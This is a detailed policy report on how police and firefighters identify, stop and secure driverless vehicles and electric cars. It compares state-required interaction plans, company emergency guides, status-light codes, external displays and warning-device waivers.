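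Fear of being sued could also deter people from using an AED. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *1999 House Standing Committee Minutes* (1999) record a January hearing on a bill that combined requirements for AED sites with immunity from civil liability for using one. The following year, Congress passed the Cardiac Arrest Survival Act, which protects most users from civil liability unless they act with something like gross negligence. No comparable disaster prompted these changes. Better technology had made it reasonable to let the public respond to cardiac arrests, which kill people one at a time, about 250,000 a year in the United States according to an American Heart Association estimate reported by CBS News.

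A driverless car could have a button for bystanders that works like an AED, with the car checking whether a request is safe before acting on it. This might work for requests to stay still. Requests to move are harder to check, because an AED has to recognize only a few heart rhythms, whereas the car would have to look for hoses, injured people and anything else in its path. The car may have stopped in the first place because it couldn't make those checks.

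### Disabling an electric car

After a serious crash, firefighters need to stop an electric car from moving or giving anyone a shock. The shutoff may be behind a panel, and its position varies between models. ISO 17840, an international standard, sets out how manufacturers should present this information to responders. Its four parts cover rescue sheets for cars, rescue sheets for heavier vehicles, a template for longer emergency response guides, and labels that show how a vehicle is powered.

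A crew would start with the label, if there is one, which resembles a hazard placard in using a fixed color and symbol. Next comes the rescue sheet for the model. NHTSA (2024) describes it as the shorter document that responders will probably consult first, with the guide for details. The sections of the guide are in the order in which a crew would need them, as ISO's *Road vehicles* shows:

1. Identify the vehicle.
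2. Keep it from moving, and stabilize it.
3. Disable direct hazards, including the high-voltage system.
4. Reach the people inside.
5. Deal with stored energy, fire or water.
6. Tow and store the vehicle.

For the third step, crews often cut a marked loop of low-voltage cable. This opens switches in the battery pack and disconnects the pack from the rest of the car. A vandal with the right tools could do the same, since little more than a closed hood or panel protects the loop, but the result is usually a car that won't drive.

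Cutting the loop does not drain the battery. The energy left in a damaged battery, called stranded energy, can shock responders or start another fire after they put out the first. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated four battery fires in Teslas from 2017 and 2018. Three followed severe crashes, and NTSB's *Risks to Emergency Responders from High-Voltage, Lithium-Ion Battery Fires* (2021) states that all three of those batteries reignited.

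The board also reviewed the emergency guides of 36 manufacturers. *NTSB says vehicle battery fires pose risks to 1st responders* (2021), an Associated Press report on Click2Houston, says all of them explained how to reduce the risk of shock, including how to disconnect the battery, but none covered how to limit the danger from energy still in the battery, such as where to spray water to cool it. The board's own wording on firefighting was a little milder. It said "most" guides lacked the necessary details for the particular vehicle, as quoted in KSL's *U.S. safety board urges automakers to improve EV fire response guides*.

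Some guides were much worse than others. InsideEVs reported that the board had checked them against 11 questions, and that the guides for four vehicles, including the Volkswagen e-Golf, satisfied only one. Every manufacturer had written a guide, so a regulator that only counted them would have found no problem. The deficiencies appeared only when someone independent compared the guides with what had happened at real fires.

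The board recommended that manufacturers follow ISO 17840 and that NHTSA consider the guides in its safety ratings for new cars. NHTSA (2021) preferred to work directly with responders, but later went further than the board had asked. Since December 22, 2025, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; FMVSS No. 305a Electric-Powered Vehicles* (2024) has required manufacturers to submit a rescue sheet and a guide in the ISO format before they first sell or lease a model. The board told NHTSA that this was better than what the board had proposed.

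Anyone can now look up a vehicle by make and model in NHTSA's public database, *Emergency Response Guides*. The guides are also for "second responders", including tow truck drivers, who have to transport and store a battery that may catch fire again. NHTSA won't alter what manufacturers submit, and the manufacturers remain responsible for mistakes. A common format makes a missing section easier to spot, but it can't ensure that the advice is right.

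The four Tesla fires prompted the American rule, but the ISO standard is older, and its first part dates from 2015. In *A new world wide ISO standard for vehicle rescue & marking*, published by the international firefighters' association CTIF, Major Tom Van Esbroeck, one of the standard's Belgian backers, points to the growing variety of fuels, each of which needs its own approach and equipment. The 2012 crash in Sierre, Switzerland, where a Belgian coach hit a tunnel wall and 28 people died, may also have played a part. *ISO 17840 Rescue Information*, Van Esbroeck's slide presentation of the standard, begins with lessons from it.

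The American rule leaves out the ISO label on the vehicle's exterior. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked for standardized markings that would show responders the electrical hazards and where to isolate them. NHTSA replied that this was beyond the scope of the rule, although high-voltage cables must be orange and some states require special license plates or other exterior markings. A crew facing a badly burned car may therefore have to work out its make and model before finding the right sheet.

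## Interaction plans: what companies tell police and firefighters

Interaction plans are the driverless vehicle industry's counterpart to rescue sheets. California has required them since April 2018, when it first let companies run cars on public roads with no driver. Texas has enforced a similar requirement since May 2026. Both states list the subjects a plan must cover and let each company decide how to explain them.

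### What the law requires

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2018 rule, lists eight subjects for a "law enforcement interaction plan". Companies had to review the plan at least once a year, email it to the California Highway Patrol and give other agencies in the area a web address for it.

An earlier draft would have made companies explain how officials could check that the remote operator was a licensed driver. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), the department replaced this with a requirement that a remote operator be available whenever the vehicle was running. This was a good change, because an officer dealing with a stalled car needs to reach someone more than they need proof of a license.

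Waymo published a guide that October for its self-driving Chrysler Pacifica minivans. According to Government Fleet's *How Police Will Interact with Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), it came with a 24-hour emergency hotline, and callers would identify the car by its number.

The plans could be hard to find. The 2018 rule didn't require companies to make them public. MuckRock's *CA DMV Self Driving Vehicle Law Enforcement Interaction Plans* (2021) shows a member of the public getting copies from the DMV through a public records request. Officers could look on a Highway Patrol SharePoint site, according to California Highway Patrol's *Interaction with SAE Level 3 Autonomous Vehicles*, but only if they knew about the site.

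California's current rule dates from April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* renames the document a "First Responder Interaction Plan", requires companies to publish it, and lists 15 subjects for it to cover. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a 2025 law on commercial driverless vehicles, lists four.

| What the plan must cover | California, 2018 | California, 2026 | Texas, SB 2807 |
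|---|---|---|---|
| How to reach the company's remote staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to tell whether the vehicle is driving itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to confirm that self-driving is off | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| How to get it off the road | Yes | Yes, with towing | Yes, with towing |
| Where to find registration and insurance | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Where and when the vehicle can operate | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
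| Electrical hazards | Electric and hybrid vehicles | Yes, with how to cut the power | Not listed |
| How to approach it safely | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| How to find passengers and get them out | Not listed | Yes, with where to cut the body | Not listed |
| Special fire hazards | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Anything else the company thinks hazardous | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In California, plans for heavy trucks must include five more items, mostly about roadside inspections. For example, the company must describe how the truck will get to the inspection area without endangering anyone, and certify that remote staff won't move it unless an officer tells them to.

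For a crew with a blocked road, the most important of the new Californian items is that the plan must have instructions that let responders drive or remove the vehicle "independently or in concert with" the company's remote staff. The word "or" weakens this considerably, because a company could apparently comply with a procedure that works only while the remote staff are on the phone.

The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists annual updates among the highlights, although the 2018 rule already required a yearly review. The new requirement is that companies revise their plans in light of incidents involving responders. If they change a vehicle in a way that affects how responders deal with it, they must submit a new plan before the changed vehicle goes on the road. That should help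 with overnight software changes, provided companies recognize which changes matter to someone outside the vehicle.

In February 2025, interaction plans were still voluntary in Texas, and the state's Department of Transportation told responders that some companies would share theirs on request. That May, Fortune (2025) reported that Austin officials were waiting for key information about Tesla's upcoming robotaxi service and had no power to demand it before the launch.

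SB 2807 closed that gap by requiring any company that carries goods or passengers without a human driver to file a plan with the state's Department of Public Safety and get an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. Operating without either is a criminal offense, and each day counts as a separate offense. Enforcement began on May 28, 2026, according to San Saba News' *Texas begins enforcement of commercial automated vehicle requirements* (2026). The law doesn't cover private owners.

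It also doesn't require anyone to judge the plan. The company certifies that it has submitted one, and the department must approve any complete application. Afterwards, the state has little power to act on a bad plan. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), an information sheet for officers, explains that the department can act on a safety complaint only if a vehicle is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. Confusing instructions alone would rarely meet that test. The federal review of electric car guides showed that a company can write a guide and still leave responders badly informed.

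### Waymo's guide, page by page

Waymo's 35-page *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) covers the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric car. After the cover and contents, it has 12 pages of introduction, 10 on approaching, disabling and towing the car, and 11 on its electrical and other physical hazards. The hazard pages come partly from Jaguar's instructions for responders.

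Waymo says its guide moves from general orientation to specific situations. It also says the guide is for "trained first responders" and assumes "a professional-level background" in responding safely to emergencies. Much of the guide does need that background. For example, the section on cutting into a car's body is no use to someone who has never done it.

The guide's order suits training better than an emergency. Probably the most useful advice, which anyone can follow, doesn't come until page 17, after pages on the company logo, the sun visors where Waymo keeps the registration, and the weather in which the car can drive. Waymo explains there that the car will not drive itself while any door is open. It tells responders to keep a door open until they have turned the car off or cut its 12-volt supply, and to break a window if the doors are locked and they have to get in at once.

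The contents page lists page 17 under "Ensuring the vehicle will not drive autonomously", and a calm reader would find it in a few seconds. If the heading read "Open a door to stop it driving off", the reader would not need to turn to the page.

To follow other instructions, the reader has to flip between pages. The steps for disconnecting the 12-volt battery, on page 27, begin with opening the hood, the trunk and all the doors. But the trunk latch doesn't work in autonomous mode (page 22), and responders have to call Waymo to take the vehicle out of that mode (page 20). For the hood release, page 27 refers to page 19, which is about the parking brake; the label for the hood release is on page 22. The footer of one page has the name of another Waymo vehicle, the Zeekr RT.

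These mistakes are small, and most readers would get past them. But they turn up quickly when someone who has never seen the car tries to follow the steps in order. California's rule requires companies to review their plans, but not to test them this way.

If nobody can reach the company in an emergency, Waymo tells responders to use "appropriate means" to move the car off the road, though this will probably damage its sensors. A tow truck driver will know what those means are, but a patrol officer may not. Even so, having the company's written consent to the damage is useful.

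### The same questions in other plans

By February 27, 2026, Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 plans from 16 companies, since Torc and Zoox each had two. Anyone can open the page, which is clearly better than having to file a records request. The plans are listed by company name, so the page helps only if the officer can tell which company's vehicle is in the road.

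Nearly any officer will want to know where the papers are, whether the vehicle is still driving itself and whom to call. The table below draws on Waymo's guide, on Zoox (2025) for that company's Toyota Highlander test cars, and on PlusAI's *First Responder Interaction Plan* and Kodiak's instructions for trucks. The last row covers a newer vehicle, Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, and is based on Tesla's *Cybercab Rescue Sheet* and The Autopian's *The First Responders Guide to the Tesla Cybercab Was Released*, which quotes the company's plan.

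| Vehicle | Where the papers are | How to tell whether it is driving itself | Whom to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Jaguar | Both front sun visors | Try to change gear or switch the car on or off. If either works, self-driving is off | Hotline, QR code on the front side windows, or buttons on the steering wheel |
| Zoox test car | Center console | An "A" above the picture of the car on the screen means that it is on | Phone number on the plan's pages |
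| PlusAI truck | Binder in the passenger door pocket | A flashing amber light on the side sensor pod means that it is on | PlusAI fleet support |
| Kodiak truck | Box at the rear of the cab, passenger side | Flashing amber beacons mean that the truck is immobilized | Kodiak Command Center, 24 hours a day |
| Tesla Cybercab | Contact Tesla to check them | Rapidly flashing hazard lights mean that it is off | Tesla Robotaxi Support |

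The differences in the first column are only annoying, because an officer who looks in the wrong place loses a minute and the company can say where to look. Tesla's arrangement is the weakest of these, because an officer who can't reach the company can't check the car's registration or insurance with it.

The second column shows a more serious problem. Waymo's test and Zoox's symbol both require somebody to be in the car or close enough to see its screen. PlusAI and Kodiak, whose plans are on the same Texas page, use lights visible from a distance, but a flashing amber light means opposite things on their trucks. An officer who learned Kodiak's meaning first could walk in front of a PlusAI truck that was ready to drive. Under the American symbol standard, this is a critical confusion.

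Tesla's plan for its Model Y robotaxis has a different weakness. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, nobody will be in the driver's seat when the car is in autonomous mode, but an empty seat doesn't distinguish a car in that mode from a parked one. Gold "Robotaxi" lettering distinguishes the dedicated vehicles from the Model Ys that people own.

QR codes also differ in what they do. Waymo's connects the responder to a specialist, while Tesla's, in a bottom corner of the windshield, opens the plan. Torc Robotics' *First Responder Quick Reference* (2026) describes a code for the plan next to a phone number on both sides of the truck. Torc's arrangement is the safest for a stranger, who can call if the plan is too long.

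The controls for switching off self-driving vary too. Bot Auto's *First Responder Interaction Plan* lists engaging the truck's parking brake as one way to do it. In Waymo's Jaguar, nobody can work the parking brake by hand until self-driving is off, so an officer who had learned the truck's method could not use it in the car.

Learning one company's plan helps somewhat with the next. All of these companies have people responders can contact, and most want the caller to give a location and some way to identify the vehicle. An open door stops both the Waymo and the Cybercab from driving off. But if responders can't reach Tesla, its *2026 Cybercab Emergency Response Guide* tells them to "cage" the car first, which means blocking it in front, behind and at the sides where its cameras can see. A lone officer with one patrol car can't do that, and officers who remembered only Waymo's advice would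 skip this step and go directly to the door.

An officer who has never read a plan could use parts of one, mainly the phone number and the simplest stop instruction. Some companies make those parts easier to find. Bot Auto prints its emergency number at the top of its pages, so a responder who opens the plan in the wrong place still sees it. Motional, another robotaxi developer, arranges its Nevada plan as numbered steps. Step 4 is to press a red button between the front seats to turn off self-driving, but according to a note, some of the cars have no red button.

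### Guidance that covers every company

The Texas scenario guide is the most thorough attempt in these sources to start from the officer's job instead of the company's vehicle. Its 19 scenarios fall into six groups. Six scenarios cover crash response, five cover traffic or parking management, and three cover routine police stops. The remaining five cover truck inspections, a pursuit, an incapacitated passenger and the emergency disabling of a driverless vehicle.

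Each scenario names the responders it is for, describes the situation and gives the steps in order. The researchers started with responders' existing procedures and marked in blue the steps they added because of the automation. This is a sensible way to teach, because an experienced officer already knows how to handle a crash and needs only to find the two or three things that are different.

A companion booklet has photographs of the vehicles, and the separate contact sheet lists the hotlines. Together they come fairly close to the combined guide that Trefz and colleagues want. But the steps are recommendations, and they can't be fully uniform because the vehicles differ. They draw on the companies' own plans, so where two companies use the same light in opposite ways, officers still have to consult the individual company's plan.

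Keeping such a guide current also takes a lot of work. Trefz and colleagues warned that Texas regulations and the companies operating there had changed significantly during their study. Within months, the scenario guide was out of date on a basic point, its statement to cities that Texas didn't require interaction plans.

The industry has its own guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which the Texas guide lists as a resource. Waymo cites one of the group's documents when it describes its support staff, placing remote workers in a category called "indirect interactions", separate from the roadside staff who come to the scene. Shared terms like these make it easier for companies and regulators to compare arrangements, but they do little for an officer who wants to know whether anyone is coming.

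Texas also has a simpler tool that works across companies, a state website where officers can look up a vehicle or operator to see whether it has an authorization. Officers can't use the website to stop a truck, but the state could presumably add the hotline and the stop instruction to the same page, with access limited to officials if the companies objected to publishing their numbers.

### Training as the companies' answer

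The main argument for separate plans is that the vehicles differ. A tractor-trailer has air brakes and a lock box, an ordinary car has a gear selector, and a Cybercab has no manual controls for a person to take over. Companies therefore rely on training to teach responders the details. On this view, it makes sense for Waymo to assume that its guide's readers are trained, because the guide is meant to support a course and remind people of it afterwards.

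California now requires companies to offer regular training to responders where they operate, and to send the DMV the course outline, dates and agencies. The DMV will be able to see from these records who received training, but finding out how many of them could still stop the car six months later would require a test.

Companies put real effort into working with police and firefighters. Aurora's *First Responders* describes more than 10 data collection events, including work with police and fire crews in Frisco, Texas, and with the Ohio State Highway Patrol. The events produced over 800 road tests with responders, and Aurora says police feedback influenced the design of its trucks. The number of tests doesn't show how many officers were trained, and much of the tests' value lies in improving how the trucks handle encounters with responders.

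Other companies leave it to responders to request training. Tesla's *First Responder Information for Robotaxi* invites them to email for in-person or virtual sessions. A big-city department with a training division will probably do so, but a rural sheriff's office may not think of it until a driverless car has stopped in front of an ambulance.

The Texas Department of Transportation says in an introductory packet for companies that the state has nearly 2,800 law enforcement agencies, and fire departments would add to that total. If the 16 companies on the state's list each trained every agency once, they would have to hold nearly 45,000 sessions. The real need is much smaller because most agencies will never deal with all 16 companies. But long-distance trucks pass through many counties, and officers change jobs and forget their training. Firehouse's warning about lack of practice with the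 chemical guidebook applies here too.

Torc gets around this for now by having support staff ride in the cab, wait on foot near the truck or follow in an escort vehicle, so an officer normally has somebody to ask. This loses the company much of the financial benefit of a driverless truck, and it presumably won't do it forever.

Training is therefore a reasonable solution for Waymo and the police in Phoenix or San Francisco, who deal with the same kind of car every day, but a much weaker one for an officer who encounters an unfamiliar self-driving truck once in a career.

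### The argument over one format

The main argument for a mandatory format is that it would help that second officer. If the first page of every plan had the same headings in the same order, anyone who had read one plan would know where to look in the others. Gaps would also be obvious, because a company with no answer to "How do I move it if nobody picks up?" would have to find one or leave the space blank.

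There are sound objections to a fixed form. It can go out of date as vehicles change, and some boxes won't apply to some machines, such as gear selector instructions for a car that has no gear selector. Companies might also write just enough to fill each box. An official format could give responders false confidence, because two plans that look alike may describe vehicles that behave differently.

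The first two objections mostly concern the level of detail. A format can set the questions and leave the answers to the company, as rescue sheets for electric cars already do. NHTSA's rule on those sheets is a useful federal precedent, though it covers electrical hazards, not self-driving.

The two kinds of document are starting to merge. Tesla's rescue sheet for the Cybercab includes instructions for asking the company for control of the car to move it. A standard section on self-driving in every rescue sheet would put the information where firefighters already look. The information would have to go somewhere else for vehicles that the electric car rule doesn't cover, such as diesel trucks.

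The Texas Public Safety Commission seems able to require a common first page without another law, because SB 2807 requires companies to file their plans "in the form and manner" that the commission prescribes by rule. In February 2026, the Department of Public Safety's page simply invited companies to email their plans or submit them through an online form.

Inside Global Tech, the technology blog of the law firm Covington, warns that federal law may override California's requirements for a two-way voice link and an indicator inside the cabin. A state requirement to arrange a document in a certain order seems to face less legal risk than these equipment rules, because it doesn't change how companies build vehicles.

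On balance, it seems worth making the first page compulsory and leaving the longer guide to the company. The page should give the phone number, one way to keep the vehicle still, one way to confirm that this has worked, and what to do if nobody answers. Regulators could test it by giving it to officers who have never seen the vehicle and timing them, much as researchers timed schoolchildren using a defibrillator. But even a very good page would not stop amber from meaning "driving itself" on one truck and "immobilized" on the next. Regulators or the companies would have to agree on what the lights mean to remove that danger.

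## Marks and lights that show what the machine is and what it is doing

Agreeing on what amber means would remove one danger, but people outside a driverless vehicle also need to know its identity (whether it can drive itself), its status (whether it is driving itself now) and its intention (what it will do next, such as give way or pull out).

People can easily mistake one kind of signal for another. For example, a pedestrian may think a status light means the car has detected them and will stop, when it shows only that software is in control.

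### Recognizing the vehicle

The Texas scenario guide comes with a booklet of photographs, Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Texas Automated Vehicle Recognition Guide for First Responders* (2025), which mostly helps readers identify vehicles. The booklet's 16 entries describe each company's colors, logos and sensors. Waymo's cars are white with a cone-shaped set of sensors on the roof. May Mobility's have a green hood and a blue rear. Gatik's delivery trucks have "Autonomous Delivery Truck" written across the back of the box, the only one of these markings that needs no explanation.

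Other vehicles are harder to spot. Volkswagen's test vans have a yellow honeycomb pattern, but their sensors sit in a slight black notch that looks like a roof rack. Bot Auto's trucks can be any color and have little branding. Six of the 16 entries, including Waymo's, have no photographs because the companies didn't provide any.

Driverless vehicles have no equivalent of the chemical placard, and learning each company's colors also becomes less practical as companies come and go. Three operators, including Cruise, left Texas during the research project.

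### Status lights without a shared code

Half of the entries in the Texas guide give no way to check whether the vehicle is driving itself. Five of them, including those for Zoox and the truck developer Waabi, are marked only "not available". The other three companies, Volkswagen, Aurora and Bot Auto, had a safety driver on board who could take control, which is a reasonable answer as long as the driver is there.

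The entries that do describe lights conflict with each other. On trucks from Stack, another developer, solid green means the computer is in control and blue means it is ready to take over. Torc reverses these two colors on its newer trucks, and it has also changed its own code between models. In Torc's *First Responder Guide* (2023), green means engaged and red means available. In its *ADS Equipped Freightliner Cascadia First Responder Interaction Plan*, which covers trucks from 2024 onwards, blue means engaged, green means available but not engaged, and red means not available. Texas lists both documents, so an officer could meet either kind of truck.

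Torc's most worrying change is to the meaning of red lights. On the older model, a red light means that the system is ready to drive. On the newer trucks, all the status lights turn red when responders press a yellow override button to disable the self-driving system. An officer who learned from the newer trucks that red is safe would be wrong about the older model.

The table compares the lights by color. The entries for Stack and for Nuro, which runs small delivery vehicles on the road, come from the Texas guide. The rest come from the companies' own plans.

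| Light | Meaning on some vehicles | Meaning on others |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Driving itself (Stack, Torc 2023, Avride) | Ready, but not driving itself (Torc 2024 and later) |
| Blue | Driving itself (Torc 2024 and later, Bot Auto) | Ready, but not driving itself (Stack) |
| Red | Ready to drive itself (Torc 2023) | Unable to drive itself (Torc 2024 and later), or safety driver must take over (Stack) |
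| Flashing amber | Driving itself (PlusAI) | Immobilized (Kodiak) |
| Hazard lights | Self-driving is off (Nuro delivery vehicle) | Stopped after a fault, but possibly still active (PlusAI) |

Some of these lights are also inside the vehicle, though a cautious person would want to know whether it might drive off before climbing in. According to Torc's 2023 guide, a responder must get into the truck to see the lights. The robotaxi company Avride shows a green outline around the dashboard. For its test cars, Zoox tells responders who want physical confirmation of the mode to enter on the driver's side and press the brake pedal.

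Bot Auto now describes a blue status light on the sensor pod below each of its truck's mirrors, though its entry in the Texas guide listed none in February 2025. If the light is off, the truck has reached its safe stopped state and will not return to autonomous mode.

If an unlit lamp means "safe", people can mistake a broken lamp for a safe signal. Kodiak's beacons avoid this by flashing when the truck is immobilized. If they fail, a responder will treat a harmless truck as if it could still move, which wastes time but shouldn't hurt anybody.

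PlusAI's amber light has the same weakness as Bot Auto's blue one, but the company also tells responders not to consider the truck secure until the dashboard display shows that self-driving is off and PlusAI support staff have confirmed this. Every PlusAI truck currently has a human operator, so the conflict between its use of amber and Kodiak's is less dangerous than it would be with empty cabs, and regulators have some time to settle it.

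### The turquoise lamp

The main candidate for a common status light is a turquoise lamp. SAE International, which defines the levels of driving automation, first issued guidelines for it in May 2019 as J3134. The current version, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), covers how the lamp should perform, where it should go and when it should switch on. It is a "recommended practice", so companies don't have to follow it unless a regulator adopts it.

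Mercedes-Benz, the lamp's most prominent supporter, chose turquoise because the color is easy to see and because vehicle lights, traffic lights and emergency lights don't use it, according to Electrek (2023). The company also says turquoise did better than other colors on almost all the physiological and psychological factors it considered.

The lamps are in the car's front and rear lights and door mirrors, and they stay lit while Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's level 3 system, is driving. The company says they help police determine whether the person in the driver's seat is allowed to do something else, such as look at a screen. The firefighter's problem is different. Outsiders need such lamps least on level 3 cars, because they can ask the person in the driver's seat.

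In the United States, individual states decide whether to permit the lamps. Motor1's *Mercedes' New Automated Driving Indicator Lights Are Genius. Here's Why* reports that Nevada allows them on production cars from model year 2026 until the state changes its law. California's permit covered only test cars, for an initial two years from late 2023. A California State Assembly document argues for letting manufacturers fit the lamps so that pedestrians and police can tell when a car is driving itself, and cites recommendations from SAE, NHTSA and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators.

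When Mercedes announced the American permits, it said that neither China nor the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules most European countries apply, had a general framework for turquoise lights. The company has since pointed to draft UNECE and Chinese regulations that include the color. Its own permits are exceptions for Mercedes alone and don't require other manufacturers to fit the lights.

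Tech Briefs' *The Light That Tells You a Car Is Driving Itself* calls J3134 the only global lighting standard for automated driving, which may be true. But the standard is voluntary, so it doesn't help someone facing a truck whose maker chose to use amber lights instead.

Turquoise can also be mistaken for green or blue, which companies already use as status colors with conflicting meanings. A bystander describing the lamp to a dispatcher at night could call it either. For turquoise to work, companies would probably have to stop using green and blue on the outside of their vehicles.

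### Whether a marked car invites abuse

One argument against marking these vehicles is that people may take advantage of a car they know to be cautious. In 2016, Volvo said it would not mark the self-driving cars in a planned London trial. Erik Coelingh, one of its engineers, expected other drivers to challenge marked cars, for example by braking hard in front of them. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball similarly used game theory to argue that pedestrians who can count on a car to stop have little reason to wait for it.

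Those are predictions of hostility, but Simon Romero reported actual attacks in *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars* (2018). He wrote that people in Chandler, Arizona, had attacked Waymo's vans at least 21 times in about two years, including by throwing rocks and slashing tires. This is good evidence that some people resent the vehicles, but weak evidence against labeling them. People could already recognize the vans by their sensors, including the cone on the roof, so leaving off a lamp would not disguise them. Also, nobody compared the vans with a similar fleet that people couldn't recognize.

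The objection is stronger for cars that look ordinary, such as a Mercedes with Drive Pilot or a future robotaxi with hidden sensors. Without a lamp, other drivers would not know that such a car is driving itself, and some may use that knowledge to cut in.

Showing status only once the vehicle has stopped could limit the problem. Emergency crews would still get the information they need, and other drivers would learn nothing they could exploit in moving traffic. Kodiak's beacons already work roughly like this. Level 3 cars would still need a lamp that works while they are moving, so that a traffic officer can tell whether the driver may look at a phone.

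### Displays that show pedestrians what the car will do

Most research has focused on showing what a driverless car will do next, usually with lights or text on the outside of the car. These displays are called external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs). Pedestrians mostly decide when to cross by judging a vehicle's speed and distance, and that normally works. But a car that slows down may be letting them cross or braking for another reason, and without a driver, nobody can wave them on.

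In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether one display could suit different road users. They put 40 people in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers of ordinary cars. The cyclists pedaled a real bicycle facing a fan, and the drivers used a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met automated cars with and without a band of cyan light around all four sides, which pulsed slowly when the car was giving way. The scenes ranged from empty ones to ones in which another road user crossed the person's path.

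With the light band, people felt safer, trusted the cars more, found the system more useful and reported less mental effort. This held in all three roles, so carmakers may not need separate signals for cyclists and pedestrians. But the automated car gave way in every situation tested, so more trust was always justified. The results don't show what happens when more trust is not justified.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested that case in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022). Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator, and in two of those crossings the display came on but the car didn't slow down. The first time this happened, 35% walked into the road. They had just seen the display work correctly many times, and real pedestrians would come to rely on it in the same way.

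A display that works properly can still mislead people when there is more than one vehicle. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people each crossed a virtual street 18 times, with automated cars in two lanes. Only the cars in one lane gave way. Some cars had no display, some showed an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), and some described what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"). The headset tracked where people looked.

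The displays increased mental effort and drew people's eyes to vehicles that didn't matter yet. The more serious problem arose when cars gave way in the lane the pedestrian was not dealing with at that moment. If a car in the far lane shows "Walk" while one in the near lane keeps coming, the message is correct for the far lane, but a person who follows it may step in front of the nearer car.

Descriptions such as "Braking" took more attention, while instructions such as "Walk" led to more misjudgments when the lanes conflicted. "Walk" suggests that the whole road is safe to cross, but other cars may not stop. If a company has to choose, the description seems better, since a moment's extra thought is less dangerous than stepping out at the wrong time.

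Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they looked at the relevant cars and waited less time than was normal in comparable crossings without the misleading signal. Some of them may just have been crossing efficiently, so the results don't directly show how many collisions would occur. The participants were aged 20 to 28 and nearly all postgraduates. Children and older people might do worse, and a light doesn't help people who can't see it. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with visual impairments preferred clear speech.

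Together, the three experiments suggest that these displays make people more comfortable, but that this comfort is safe only when the signal is correct and applies to the whole crossing. A company that wants to fit one should test it with failures and conflicting traffic, and check whether people understand the symbol.

The research and the standard also conflict, because they give different meanings to cyan and turquoise, two blue-greens that most people would struggle to tell apart. In Colley's experiment, a pulsing cyan band means that the car is giving way, while a steady turquoise lamp under J3134 means only that the car is driving itself. Someone who confused the two could walk in front of a car that had no intention signal.

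### The warning triangles nobody can set out

Other drivers also need to know when a truck has stopped, but a driverless truck has nobody to put out warning triangles or flares. In the US, the driver of a truck that stops on a highway or its shoulder must put out three reflective triangles, or burning flares. According to the rule quoted in the trucking magazine Land Line, one triangle goes close to the truck, one about 30 meters behind it, and one about 30 meters ahead.

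Waymo and Aurora asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, refused in December 2024. FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks* reports that the agency found too little data to support the request. According to FMCSA, the request also covered "other similarly situated companies" and variants of the beacons, so the agency would have been approving lights it had not seen.

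Aurora took the agency to court, arguing that oncoming vehicles had killed many drivers while they were placing triangles, and that the agency was only now starting to study whether triangles prevent crashes, more than 50 years after requiring them. This is a fair point, because the agency was asking for evidence about beacons that it did not have about triangles.

In October 2025, the agency gave Aurora a three-month waiver, and Aurora said it would drop the lawsuit, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2025) requires amber beacons at least 100 inches (about 2.5 meters) above the ground, with at least one facing forward and at least one on each side of the cab facing backward. It allows the truck to be up to 122 inches wide with the beacons fitted, presumably so that drivers behind can see them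 past the trailer.

A second waiver letter followed in January 2026. By April, Aurora had applied for a five-year exemption, and FMCSA asked for public comment on the application in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). Other companies with level 4 trucks could use the same exemption if they notified the agency first.

Aurora still had little evidence that beacons work as well as triangles. PolicyRisk, which summarizes federal notices, reports that 34 trucks drove over 500,000 miles during the first waiver, with the beacons on for nearly 10 hours. Drivers seldom hit a stopped truck, so 10 hours without a crash would be weak evidence. A trial that measured how early approaching drivers slow down or change lanes would be more useful.

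On a straight road, the beacons may well be good enough. A car at 65 miles per hour covers 30 meters in about a second, so the triangle gives its driver little extra warning if a high flashing light is visible from much farther away. The beacons can also start as soon as the truck stops, and nobody has to walk along the shoulder. The case for them is weaker just past a bend or the top of a hill, where the road may hide the truck but not a triangle some distance behind it.

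The waivers have also given amber lights on driverless trucks an almost official meaning, that the truck has stopped. Kodiak says its beacons follow the federal exemption and flash at a different rate from the hazard lights. It would therefore make more sense for PlusAI to change its amber light than for Kodiak to change its beacons.

Flashing beacons can mean that a self-driving truck has stopped without meaning that it is unable to start again. Aurora describes its beacons as a warning to other road users that the truck has stopped. Kodiak says that while its beacons are flashing, the truck cannot start driving itself again without authorization from its command center. An officer who had learned Kodiak's meaning might assume that it also applied to an Aurora truck. Regulators could prevent this mistake by allowing the beacons to flash only when the truck cannot drive off.

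### Delivery robots and walking robots

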